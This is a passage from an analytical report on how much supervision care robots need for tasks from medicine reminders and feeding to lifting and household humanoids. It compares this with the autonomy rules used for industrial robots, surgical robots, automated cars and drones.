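Barcelona has placed 600 talking robots in private homes and care centres. Nobody will watch each one for 400 hours before it works alone, and most of what these robots do doesn't require it. Deciding whether a robot may act alone gets harder when its work involves touching people, so the tasks below run from reminders to lifting. Household humanoids come last because their makers want them to do nearly everything.

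### Reminders and companionship

Barcelona's robots add to the remote help that older people living alone already receive, according to TechRider, a Romanian technology site relaying a Reuters report. The robots are about 1.35 m tall and have a touchscreen, and the programme mainly serves people in the early stages of cognitive decline. Irene Veglison, who is 67, has one that wakes her, reminds her of medicines and appointments, and wishes her good night. In an emergency, staff can remotely switch on its camera to check on her. A city official hopes that the robots will one day detect falls and alert staff by themselves. Until then, Veglison's on-call supervision depends on somebody reporting trouble, so it does not cover a fall that leaves her unable to call.

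The purpose is narrow and involves almost no contact, although Veglison has danced with her robot, which would be risky for someone with poor balance. The failures that matter most are a missed prompt and a wrong one. After a missed prompt, there are usually hours to act if somebody finds out. The alerts to a remote caregiver that the University of New Hampshire planned are one way to make that happen.

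A wrong prompt is harder to catch. Suppose the robot loses its connection and then reminds a woman to take a tablet she has already taken. If she doesn't remember the first one, she may take a second. No alert goes out, because the robot gave its reminder and she followed it. A double dose of some medicines, such as insulin, can put a person in hospital. A locked dispenser that releases one dose at a time would protect her better than supervision would.

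Prompting the wrong person can also cause a double dose. The Stretch robot in the Marquis apartment uses its cameras and sensors around the home to work out who is in the room, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*. The couple also keep the robot's care protocol on the wall so a visiting nurse can see what it should say and when.

The evidence is limited but easy to improve. The *Co-STAR* exercise trial lasted only a week. Barcelona's robots could produce far more data, since 600 of them giving one medicine reminder a day would give 219,000 a year. The programme has €3.8 million of European recovery money, and a little of that would be worth spending on counting how many doses people missed or took twice.

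Robots can provide company, lead exercise and give ordinary reminders without supervision. Medicine reminders need on-call supervision if the person might ignore them or forget what they have taken. On-call supervision is enough to meet the takeover criterion because a supervisor who hears of a missed dose the same morning can usually still act. A pharmacist might want a person present for the most dangerous drugs, while a daughter who lives two hours away might accept a less reliable arrangement because her father would get no reminders without the robot.

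### Carrying supplies

Moxi, a wheeled robot with one arm, carries medicines, samples and supplies around American hospitals. Its maker, Diligent Robotics, has claimed more than a million deliveries. If a million deliveries had passed without an injury, the true injury rate would very probably be below three per million. But the delivery total doesn't show how many injuries occurred, or how often a nurse or remote employee had to help the robot past a door or into a lift. A care home considering Moxi should ask for those figures, and for the share of trips made near people with walking frames.

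Lio, from the Swiss company F&P Robotics, works closer to residents. Mišeikis and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Lio* as a mobile robot with an arm, padded all over in artificial leather, with limits on its speed and force. They report that it already worked autonomously in several healthcare facilities, following a timetable and recharging itself when idle. They developed the robot themselves, and they describe its abilities more fully than its failures. The padding makes a bump less painful, but the arm can fail in ways a closed cabinet can't, such as by dropping something in a resident's path.

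How soon a stranded robot gets help depends on how many caregivers are on duty. Stegner and Mutlu (2022), in *Designing for Caregiving*, studied the work of seven caregivers at a senior living facility in the American Midwest. The facility's 60 assisted-living apartments had caregivers at all hours, at least one for every ten residents. Its 85 independent-living apartments had two caregivers by day, one in the evening and one on call at night. A delivery robot that stops across a doorway at three in the morning might get help within minutes in assisted living but wait far longer in independent living.

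On-call supervision is enough for these robots in corridors where people can notice them and step aside. The robot's own protective stop has to prevent collisions, while the supervisor moves the robot out of the way, picks up what it dropped and helps anyone it has upset. The robot can work unsupervised in a locked service corridor with no residents.

Whether a robot meets the criteria depends on the limits on its purpose, especially which people it may meet. A hospital logistics manager might say that such robots already work unsupervised, since nobody watches them drive. A nurse on a dementia unit might want someone to walk beside the same machine. Both could be right about their own corridors, because the robot meets different people in each.

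### Patrolling and fetching at home

Robots have operated in older people's homes for about a decade. *Hobbit* (Bajones, Fischinger and colleagues, 2018) describes a wheeled robot with an arm that was tested in the homes of 18 people aged 75 or over in Austria, Greece and Sweden. Its tasks included picking things up and helping after a fall. It operated autonomously for a total of 371 days, or about three weeks per person. One of the main lessons was that people misinterpreted what the robot was doing, which the researchers say they could only have discovered in real homes.

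The STRANDS project tried longer runs in larger buildings, including a care home in Vienna. In *The STRANDS Project*, Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2017) report 104 days of operation over four deployments in care and security, during which the robots drove 116 km. The deployments show that a robot could find its way around a working care home ten years ago, but they are much weaker evidence that it could hand things to residents, because the tasks were mostly moving about and giving information.

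More recent home robots have better arms, but a person often still controls them. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) mentions a teleoperated robot with an arm that spent weeks with a user and also fed them. So the robots that fetch things in private homes and those that run there without a supervisor are mostly different, or are the same model doing different tasks, as with the Stretch 4.

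A robot doesn't need an arm to patrol, and the value of patrolling depends on how often the robot comes past. The rough limit used earlier for someone who can't get up was an hour on the floor. If a carer needs 10 minutes to reach the person after an alert, the robot has to check every room at least every 50 minutes. If it recognises only nine out of ten people who are lying on the floor, the tenth has to wait for another round and could lie there for an hour and 50 minutes before anyone arrives. The robot also can't find someone who is lying on the floor of a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter.

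A patrol robot should therefore add to the checks that staff or relatives already make. If it replaces those checks, people who have fallen may be found later than before. When Brenda Marquis goes out, she trusts that "Robbie's gonna take care of him". That is reasonable for reminders, but it would be dangerous to assume the same about falls.

Robots can patrol with on-call supervision. They can also fetch closed, unbreakable objects this way for a clear-headed person who is sitting down and doesn't need to lean on anything. Someone should watch if the person has poor balance or the robot is carrying hot tea. The supervision needed depends on how a task can fail, because the worst failures, such as a resident pulling herself up on the robot, happen while every part works normally.

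People disagree mostly about what would happen without the robot. Someone who uses a wheelchair and drops her phone ten times a day may reasonably let a robot pick it up with nobody on call, since otherwise she would be without it until the evening. An occupational therapist who has seen residents overreach for things would be more hesitant to agree.

### Feeding

Obi is a small robot arm that sits on a table beside a plate with four compartments. The person presses one switch to choose a compartment and another to bring the spoon to their mouth. DESīN's *Obi User Manual* (2018), which covers an earlier model, instructs users to "Only use Obi with a caregiver's supervision." It restricts the device to people who can chew and swallow, sit upright enough, control their head well enough, understand how to use it and make decisions about eating. Someone with a swallowing disorder may use it only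 if an experienced physician or therapist considers it safe. The manual also forbids using Obi for medicines.

The newest trial is encouraging but small. *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (Fairman et al., 2026) tested the third-generation Obi for a week in the homes of people with severe arm impairments. Among the 15 users who completed the study, the average self-feeding impairment score fell from 3.8 to 0.6, with no adverse events or malfunctions. However, the manufacturer ran the study, its staff screened the participants, and nobody has validated the scale. The study also excluded people whose cognitive impairments would have prevented meaningful participation, so the results don't apply to most residents of a dementia unit.

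If all 15 users had eaten three meals a day with the robot for seven days, they would have eaten only 315 meals with it. Even 315 meals without an adverse event can't rule out a rate of about one event per 105 meals, or one every five weeks for each user. Longer use of earlier models makes a rate that high unlikely. Fairman and colleagues write that major regulatory databases contain no adverse events for Obi, but these databases include only reported events.

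More capable robots can recognise food and find the mouth by themselves. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports laboratory tests of one such robot with eight people with disabilities and a home test with Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia. Nanavati and colleagues put the cost of that robot at $400,000, compared with about $50,000 for their own and under $9,000 for an Obi. Most feeding research still takes place in laboratories, according to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026).

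The University of Washington group took its robot out of the laboratory. The user taps a piece of food in a camera picture on a phone or tablet, and a robot arm spears it with a fork, finds the user's face and brings the food to the mouth. The arm stops if it meets more than 1 newton of force as it approaches the face. It also stops if the safety software sends no all-clear signal for half a second, or if the user presses a stop button kept within reach.

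In the group's first study, six people with motor impairments each ate a meal in a cafeteria, office or conference room. Added together, their results look like this:

| What Nanavati and colleagues counted | Six meals, about five hours in total |
|---|---|
| Attempts to pick up food | 182, of which 137 succeeded (75%) |
| Range between users | 65% to 88% |
| Bites that arrived where the user could eat them | 94% for one user, 100% for the others |
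| Typical time per bite | 1 minute to 2 minutes 26 seconds |
| Problems that users solved themselves | 47 |
| Interventions by researchers | 24, between 1 and 10 per meal |

People without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds per bite. The 24 interventions amount to nearly 500 per 100 hours, about 2,000 times the limit of 0.25 in the Wybe Labs draft. The comparison is a little unfair, because the draft counts only interventions that the robot's behaviour made necessary, and some of the 24 consisted of moving a plate or restarting a program. Dropping a piece of broccoli also doesn't injure anyone. But a person who can't move their arms would still need someone nearby to move the plate, and at this rate they would need help several times an hour.

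The second study put the robot in one user's home for five days. The user, Jonathan Ko, is a community researcher and co-author who has a high spinal cord injury and normally depends on caregivers to eat (University of Washington, *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab*, 2025). He ate ten meals with the robot. By itself, it picked up at least 80% of the bites in five meals and brought at least 80% to his mouth in six. In the other meals, he took over more of the work.

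At Ko's home, the robot had a more worrying problem than dropping food. In some lighting, it found his face so unreliably that he didn't want it to approach on its own, in case it came near his eyes. Once, reflections on his forehead stopped it from finding his face until a caregiver put a cap on his head. Ko also adjusted the arm's resting position so that a single button press would swing the fork straight to his mouth, without the robot having to find his face. He could explain how the robot failed and had worked out what to do about it. An operator should be able to do this, and a confused person could not have.

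Ko ate while a caregiver did the laundry, but he couldn't work while eating because he had to keep his attention on the robot. An occupational therapist judged that he had moved from "dependent" to "supervision", meaning that a caregiver stands by to help now and then. A researcher also monitored the software throughout, so the ten meals don't show what would have happened with only the caregiver there.

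### Do people want the robot to decide more?

*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) tested whether users want a feeding robot to be as autonomous as possible. If they did, the case for leaving them alone with it would be stronger. The study had ten participants with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57. In one mode, they chose how the robot should spear a piece of fruit, when it should approach and at what angle. In each of three other modes, the robot made one of these choices. The researchers also planted errors to see how participants reacted.

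The ten participants showed no statistically significant preference for any mode. The abstract's conclusion is that "more autonomy is not always better", but a test with ten people could easily miss a real preference in either direction. The difference was clearer on the questions about autonomy, where the six participants with the more severe impairments gave significantly higher scores than the other four. One of them disliked going step by step and wanted to say "give me food" and have the robot do the rest. This makes sense, since each extra choice takes more effort for someone who operates a tablet by sipping and puffing on a tube. Another participant, who owned a similar arm without any automation, estimated that feeding himself one piece of fruit with it would take 45 minutes, while the trials took a minute and a half on average.

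Participants said they would tolerate the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and making errors in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. They had only seen errors from which the robot recovered at the next attempt, while someone beside it was ready to press stop. The 25% figure is therefore not evidence that they would accept errors that injure them, such as a fork hitting the cheek.

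How much autonomy a person wants a feeding robot to have doesn't determine who should supervise it. Someone may want the robot to choose the angle of the fork but still want a carer at the table, while someone who insists on choosing every bite may want to eat alone. Gupta and colleagues also note that preferences depend on comfort and predictability as well as the amount of autonomy.

### Who has to be at the table

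*WAFFLE* (2025), the original study of the sensor glasses described earlier, includes tests in the homes of two people with motor impairments. Earlier participants had opened their mouths in anticipation of a bite, which made the feeding robot stop short, so the researchers had it complete the movement regardless once it was within 5 cm of the mouth. This makes the meal smoother, but if the person coughs at that moment, the glasses will no longer halt the fork. A force limit or a stop button has to do that, and one of the two people could barely move his head to avoid the fork.

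Robot feeding requires continuous supervision. Takeover is the deciding criterion, because choking may be silent and leaves only a few minutes to help. A clear-headed person who chooses each bite, watches it come and can stop the arm is already supervising the robot continuously, and is probably the best supervisor available for the arm. But she can't treat herself if she chokes, so she also needs someone close enough to help and a call signal that doesn't depend on her voice. If the person being fed has dementia or a swallowing disorder, the helper should sit at the table and watch throughout.

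Tim's situation is the strongest argument against this verdict. The University of Colorado Denver's *A Seat at the Table* reports that he has no way to feed himself when he is home alone. Using an Obi, which he controlled with one switch behind his head and another by his right arm, he ate an entire meal that someone had set out in advance. If a carer has to be in the house whenever he uses it, he will still miss lunch on the days when nobody is there.

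Tim's supporters could add that most adults eat alone and accept a small risk of choking. His risk may be no higher than theirs if he swallows normally, although he is less able to save himself. Eating alone would be a reasonable choice for him if a speech therapist had assessed his swallowing and he had a call button he could press with his head. But a care home should not turn one informed person's decision about his own lunch into a policy for forty residents so that it can take a carer off the dining room.

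### Dressing, washing and lifting

Most research on dressing robots involves healthy volunteers or dummies. In *Learning Garment Manipulation Policies Toward Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2022), Fan Zhang and Yiannis Demiris had a two-armed robot put hospital gowns on a medical training manikin, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time. Unlike a person, a manikin doesn't have a stiff shoulder, shiver, or try to help at the wrong moment. *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (2021) tested a robot that put shoes and jackets on able-bodied people. Participants also said whether they could see benefits for people who depend on help, but their answers don't show whether such people would find the robot safe.

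Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested a robot that pulls a sleeve onto an outstretched arm in *One Policy to Dress Them All*. In 510 attempts with 17 people, the sleeve covered 86% of the arm on average. A volunteer can pull it up the rest of the way, but someone whose arm is weak from a stroke may have to sit half dressed until a carer comes. A robot that pulls harder to finish the job could hurt the person's shoulder.

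Washing has a similar gap between what robots have demonstrated and what care requires. In 2010, King, Chen and colleagues showed in *Towards an Assistive Robot that Autonomously Performs Bed Baths for Patient Hygiene* that a robot could wipe small patches of debris off a person's arm and leg. It removed over 96% of the debris with less than 3 newtons of force. A person chose each area to clean, and the test involved one human subject and no water. Wiping dry, healthy skin shows little about whether a robot could manage a real bed bath, which involves wet skin, sore places, turning the person over, and keeping them warm and covered.

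Lifting is different because machines for it are already in use with real care recipients. Stegner and Mutlu cite an ethnographic study by Hornecker and colleagues of a robotic lifting device in care for older people. Hornecker and colleagues recommend designing for the resident, the caregiver and the robot together, not just for the resident and the robot. This fits the work, since a caregiver has to position the resident, reassure them and judge when to begin.

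*Inside Japan's long experiment in automating elder care* (Wright, 2023) reports that workers at a Japanese care home stopped using a lifting robot called Hug after a few days. They found it cumbersome and slow to wheel from room to room, which left them less time with residents. Only a few residents could use it comfortably. The account does not suggest that the robot was dangerous. But staff had to bring it, use it and take it away again, which matters to an operator that expects a lifting robot to free up staff.

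A lifting robot needs continuous supervision by a carer who is in the room and able to finish the transfer by hand. This follows from the takeover criterion, since nobody can be left hanging in a sling. Dressing and washing robots do not yet meet the criteria under any arrangement outside supervised research, because too little evidence comes from the people who would use them.

Some people with disabilities would reasonably object to this. A man who can't reach his own back might want a robot arm that holds a sponge while he moves against it, with the bathroom door shut. If the arm is weak, stays below his neck and moves only while he holds a switch, he controls it nearly as directly as a long-handled brush. Such an arm does much less than a washing robot, and could be rated more favorably if it were assessed on its own evidence.

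### Household humanoids

NEO, from the Californian company 1X, is the best-known humanoid for private homes. It is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg, has a soft body and costs $20,000. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) called it "consumer-ready" and said that from the first day it would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights. If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee guides it remotely.

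SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that when the Wall Street Journal spent a day testing NEO in October 2025, the robot didn't complete a single task by itself, and a person wearing a virtual reality headset controlled everything. Smartmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* adds that in one early press test, also under human control, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A human was choosing NEO's movements when it nearly fell, so a poor plan for the day's chores can't have been the cause, and a remote employee doesn't protect against toppling.

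1X blocks its NEO robot from cooking at first and lets owners mark rooms it may not enter, according to Smartmania. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains that an employee takes over only in sessions the owner has requested, and that the robot's ears light up blue during that time. It also suggests that NEO probably can't handle any task longer than about 30 seconds alone.

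The remote employee controls the robot and sees its view only during a teleoperation session. Between sessions, the robot works alone with nobody assigned to watch, so the employee is not a safety measure for that work. An owner who has watched the robot unload a dishwasher under human control may overestimate what it can do alone that evening.

NEO weighs less than half as much as the average humanoid in the IEEE study, but it could still injure a frail person if it fell on them. Its strength is another hazard. The company says it can lift over 68 kg, more than many older women weigh. Sooner or later, a husband whose wife has fallen will ask it to pick her up. This is foreseeable misuse, and a home robot should refuse and call for help.

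Newer reports don't change this assessment much. In *Home robots can already walk* (July 2026), Vargas praised NEO's hands for their sense of touch and control of force but wrote that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. 1X has said that use by elderly parents or people with disabilities still needs refining (eWeek, *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*). The first private customers in the United States should receive NEO by the end of 2026, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*. A lack of reported injuries would be little evidence of safety until the robot has spent much longer in ordinary homes.

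SlashGear describes a Tesla humanoid that collapsed on camera in December after its teleoperator apparently disconnected. If that explanation is right, the robot had no safe state to fall back on. Anyone who wants a humanoid near a frail relative should ask the manufacturer to demonstrate what happens when the connection drops in the middle of a step.

Household humanoids do not yet meet the criteria for care near frail people. Because they are general-purpose machines that accept almost any request and learn new skills with each update, nobody can list all their hazards. A healthy owner can use one for laundry under continuous supervision, or let a remote employee operate it in a room that the care recipient can't enter.

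Robots only become reliable by working in real homes, so somebody has to go first, and healthy volunteers who can step out of the way are suitable. The case for early use is stronger for someone with paralysis who lives alone and has no other help for most of the day. Smartmania reports that owners can steer 1X's NEO from anywhere through an app and a headset, so a daughter in another city could use it to bring her father a glass of water. He would then be relying more on her driving than on the robot's judgment, but she could not physically help him if it toppled beside his chair.

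### The six tasks compared

| Task | Purpose | Takeover | Failure modes | Evidence | Verdict, with the deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders and company | Narrow | Usually hours, if somebody learns of a missed dose | Easy to explain; double doses are the worst | 31 exercise sessions in nine homes; 600 robots placed in Barcelona | Unsupervised, but on-call for medicines (takeover) |
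| Carrying supplies | Narrow if the operator controls who is in the corridor | Too slow for collisions, enough for a blocked door | Well understood for a closed cabinet, less so with an arm | Over a million deliveries claimed for Moxi, mostly a measure of use | On-call (purpose) |
| Patrolling and fetching | Moderate | Enough for a missed fall only if rounds are frequent | People lean on the robot or misread it | 371 days with 18 Hobbit users; 104 days in STRANDS | On-call; continuous for hot drinks or poor balance (failure modes) |
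| Feeding | Narrow | Minutes for choking, with perhaps no alert | A capable user can learn them | 15 Obi3 users for a week; 16 meals in the studies by Nanavati and colleagues | Continuous, by the eater or a carer, with help close by (takeover) |
| Dressing and washing | Narrow in the laboratory, wide in a bathroom | Seconds for a twisted joint | Poorly known for stiff, weak or sore bodies | Mostly manikins and healthy volunteers | Not yet (evidence) |
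| Lifting | Narrow | Must happen at the bedside | Known, but severe | Real care homes, with a carer at the controls | Continuous (takeover) |
| Household humanoids | Almost unlimited | Too slow for a fall | No complete list is possible | Press tests and company claims | Not yet near frail people (purpose) |

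## How other sectors decide

A factory robot strong enough to lift a car door can work all night unattended, while a much weaker robot that lifts a person out of bed needs a carer beside it. Regulators of factories, surgery, road traffic and aviation have had longer than care regulators to work out when a machine may act without a person in control. Their rules are worth comparing on what uses they permit, how a person takes over from the machine, what duty there is to explain failures, and what evidence they require before a machine starts work.

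### Factories keep people away from the robot

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts. Part 1 covers how manufacturers design and build the robot. Part 2 covers how an integrator, the company that installs the robot, combines it with tools and barriers for a particular application. The 2025 edition, which took nearly eight years of work according to The Robot Report, sorts robots into new classes with their own test methods and makes explicit some requirements for safety functions that the 2011 edition only implied.

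A typical robot cell has a fence with a gate. Opening the gate stops the robot. To restart it, the worker has to leave, close the gate and press a reset button outside. This protection doesn't depend on anyone noticing a fault or reaching a button within two seconds. Where robots and workers share a space, sensors and separation distances replace the fence.

Sometimes a worker has to be inside the cell while the robot moves, for instance to program it. She then holds an enabling device, which is a three-position switch. The robot moves slowly, and only while she keeps the switch in the middle position. The robot stops if she lets go or clenches her hand in fright. The man who washes his back against a robot-held sponge could use such a switch, so that a spasm in his hand would stop the arm.

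Before the robot starts operating, the integrator assesses the risks of the application and checks that the stops and barriers work. Nobody has to collect thousands of injury-free hours beforehand, because a measured stopping time is better evidence of what would happen in a collision than a record without injuries.

The manufacturer explains to the integrator how the robot can fail, and the integrator passes this on to the factory. The American standards for mobile robots now also cover users' responsibilities during daily operations. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) announced the part that covers them, ANSI/A3 R15.08-3-2026, on 30 September. The first two parts address the companies that make and install mobile robots.

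A care home's limits on robots also fail during daily operations, and ISO 13482 mainly addresses manufacturers, so a similar standard for care homes would be useful. But a care home can't control its residents the way a factory controls its workers, by deciding who comes in, training them, and disciplining anyone who climbs the fence.

### Surgery keeps the specialist in the room

Surgery is closer to bodily care, because the patient can't move away and the robot has to touch them. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) graded all 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023 on a five-level scale.

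| Level | What the robot does | Robots | With clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | 13 |
| 2 | Carries out preset actions for one task | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Also draws up a plan for the individual patient | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Operates with little or no human involvement | 0 | – |

The three robots at Level 3 mill bone for knee and hip implants, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants. At Levels 2 and 3, the surgeon reviews the automated actions or plans and decides which the robot should carry out. While the robot mills the bone, the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool.

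Newer work places some of the same kinds of machine at a higher level. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 of a six-level scale. Despite the different levels, the surgeon's role is the same in both accounts. She approves the plan, prepares the patient and supervises continuously while the machine works.

*Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes dental robots, the most advanced of which can enter the patient's mouth and prepare the implant site by themselves. These robots too work under continuous clinical supervision. A feeding robot also enters the mouth, with a softer tool but usually with a less qualified person nearby.

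Only 19 of the 49 robots came with clinical test data, fewer than a patient might expect. Most entered the market through a procedure in which the manufacturer uses non-clinical tests to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Relying on such tests is easier to defend when a surgeon can stop the robot and finish the operation herself. Clinical data are more common at the higher levels of autonomy, but only seven robots are at those levels, too few to establish a pattern, and the count doesn't show what the FDA required in each case.

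Lee and colleagues also warn of "predicate creep", in which each new device resembles the one before it, but after several rounds the latest may differ greatly from the first. Care robots with monthly updates have the same problem, so a home should compare a new version with the one it originally tested as well as with last month's.

For three of the surgical robots, the makers' websites described machine-learning features that were missing from the FDA's summary documents. A care home should therefore ask the manufacturer which functions use machine learning, because it can't plan for failures of a controller it doesn't know about.

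Constant supervision is practical in surgery because operations are rare. If a care home resident takes half an hour over each of three meals a day, watching a robot feed her takes about 550 hours a year, roughly a third of a full-time job. Surgeons can also hold a patient still in ways that carers can't, for example by docking the eye to the laser. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure as well as the level of autonomy, and the same is true in care.

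### Cars give the driver ten seconds

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has the most detailed takeover rules of the four sectors. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver may do something else but must be able to take over. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. The 2023 version raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h.

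When the car needs the driver, it issues what the regulation calls a transition demand:

| Time after the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| At once | Shows a warning, adds a sound or vibration, suspends any film on its own screen, and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, with vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts to bring itself to a halt if the driver hasn't responded |
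| At standstill | Keeps its hazard lights on and doesn't move off again without manual input |

The car may skip the wait after a severe failure. Otherwise, it has to drive itself for more than ten seconds. At a steady 130 km/h, it covers 361 m in the ten seconds before it begins to slow down. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the usual maximum for this manoeuvre, it needs another 163 m to stop. In total, it travels more than half a kilometre in about 19 s without help from the driver.

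Ten seconds is generous compared with the average takeover times in driving experiments, but the carer who was down the hall washing someone needed nearly twenty. The care sector can't simply copy the number, but it can copy the principle that the machine stays in control until a person has taken over or the machine has reached a safe state by itself.

The car also has to check that the driver is present and available. It issues a demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It also looks for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 s. If it doesn't find them, it warns the driver and issues the demand at most 15 s later. The EU Machinery Regulation requires no such check on supervisors. Before starting a task, a care robot could ask the on-call carer to confirm on her phone that she is free, and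 stay parked if she doesn't reply.

During a takeover demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive. A lifting robot should have a safeguard at least as strict. If a carer touches its screen while someone is in the sling, the robot should keep holding the weight until she has taken control of the lowering mechanism.

If an automated car will predictably need the driver to take over, for example at a motorway exit, it must alert the driver early enough that it can still stop before the exit if nobody responds. A meal-carrying robot could do the same at a doorway it can't pass alone, by calling for help while it is still beside the wall.

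The regulation also says which collisions the car must prevent. When a slower vehicle cuts in, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s, the car must avoid it if the time to collision is longer than:

*v ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s*

Here v is the difference in speed between the two vehicles. At 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 s, so the rule doesn't rely on the driver to step in. A similar formula for care robots would help a care home decide whether the robot should have avoided a resident who stepped into its path, as long as the formula didn't depend on the resident being able to step back.

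Pedestrians are banned from the permitted roads, but a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must still avoid one who crosses in plain view at walking pace. The regulation therefore limits who may be nearby and requires protection in case that limit fails. The meal carrier also needs both safeguards, because someone may leave the dementia unit's door open.

Manufacturers must list the types of situation in which the car will prompt the driver to take over, and the severe failures after which it will stop without waiting for the driver. They demonstrate the system's safety on a track and on public roads to a technical service, an independent body that carries out the approval tests. A care home could ask its robot supplier for equivalent lists of situations and failures. The regulation's details may have changed since 2023, because a Council of the EU document lists it as due for amendment in June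 2026.

### Driverless taxis have nobody to warn

A driverless taxi can't rely on its passenger to take over. Waymo, which runs such taxis in several American cities, has remote staff who advise a car when it is stuck, for example by telling it which lane is open at an accident. In ordinary service the car still does the driving, and it has to keep everyone safe while it waits for advice. The staff therefore supervise it on call, but nobody is watching to prevent collisions.

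An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how an automatic safe state can go wrong. Another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the software didn't recognise that she was under the car. A care robot that withdraws to the wall after a fault could do similar harm if a resident's sleeve is caught in its arm. It should check that nobody is touching it or leaning on it before it withdraws.

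California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. The company eventually admitted that it had filed a false report with federal regulators. The report left out the dragging, which made it look as if the taxi had merely failed to avoid a person thrown in front of it. Incident reports therefore need to cover what the machine did after the first impact and include the recordings.

The first UN regulation for vehicles with no human driver came in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must have an audited system for managing safety over the vehicle's whole life. The manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible, validate the vehicle through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, record safety data, and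 keep monitoring and reporting once the vehicle is in use.

GlobalAutoRegs lists the new regulation as number 185. UN News expected it to enter into force about a month after the vote. That may be optimistic, since Regulation 157 entered into force seven months after adoption. With the same interval, Regulation 185 would enter into force in January 2027.

In the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one of the experts who led the drafting explained that the new rules for automated driving rely more on safety management, a safety case and reports from the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. That makes sense for a machine that faces too many situations to test one by one, and a care robot faces many too. But manufacturers write their own safety cases, so the approach depends heavily on how thoroughly auditors check them.

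Users also need to know how an automated system works and where its limits lie. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, says that the rules require clear guidance on both. It adds that a vehicle's ability to drive doesn't ensure that an ordinary person will know how to operate it safely. Care homes have the same difficulty, because staff can know a robot's manual by heart and still not know how to operate the robot safely.

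### Drones fly alone under stated conditions

In the United States, most commercial drones still fly under Part 107, a set of rules from 2016. A pilot or a chain of observers must keep the drone in sight throughout the flight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains, and a pilot may fly only one drone at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive either rule.

A regulator can limit permission to a named company, aircraft, route and purpose. RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026) reports that the FAA has allowed Skyways to fly its V2 drone from a Shell site in Louisiana to a Shell platform at sea, to inspect a pipeline route and simulate a delivery. An authorisation this specific doesn't show that the V2 would be safe over a town.

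Waivers are slow and few. National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* calls them complex to obtain and restrictive. The FAA therefore proposed Part 108 in August 2025, to make flights beyond sight routine. Its main features are:

- Drones may not carry people (DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025)).
- They must stay at or below 400 feet and take off from access-controlled sites with boundaries that the FAA has approved (Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*).
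- Responsibility for safety management, maintenance and oversight moves from the individual pilot to the organisation (National Law Review).

The last change would suit the care sector. If a robot hurts a resident at night because one carer was supervising it while washing someone else, the main fault lies with whoever planned the shift.

Part 108 was not yet law in early December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the White House office that reviews regulations had been considering the final text since 10 July. The legal deadline was 7 December. The FAA had already missed its earlier deadline for publishing the proposal by almost a year.

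The most disputed part of the proposal would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances, with exceptions such as near airports. The FAA reopened public comment on this part in January. Ryan adds that a later report by Congress's audit office found gaps in the agency's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid each other.

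In care, the equivalent would be to give residents a tag that the robot can detect and expect those without one to keep clear. A pilot can install a transmitter and learn the rule, but a resident with dementia may take off the tag and forget that the robot exists. A tag can therefore be an extra protection, but the robot still has to avoid people who aren't wearing one.

The European Union sorts drone flights by risk under Regulation 2019/947. In the lowest category, the pilot must keep the drone in sight. To fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight, an organisation usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. It can instead declare that it follows a standard scenario. One such scenario allows flights up to 1 km from the pilot, or 2 km with observers, over controlled ground in thinly populated areas.

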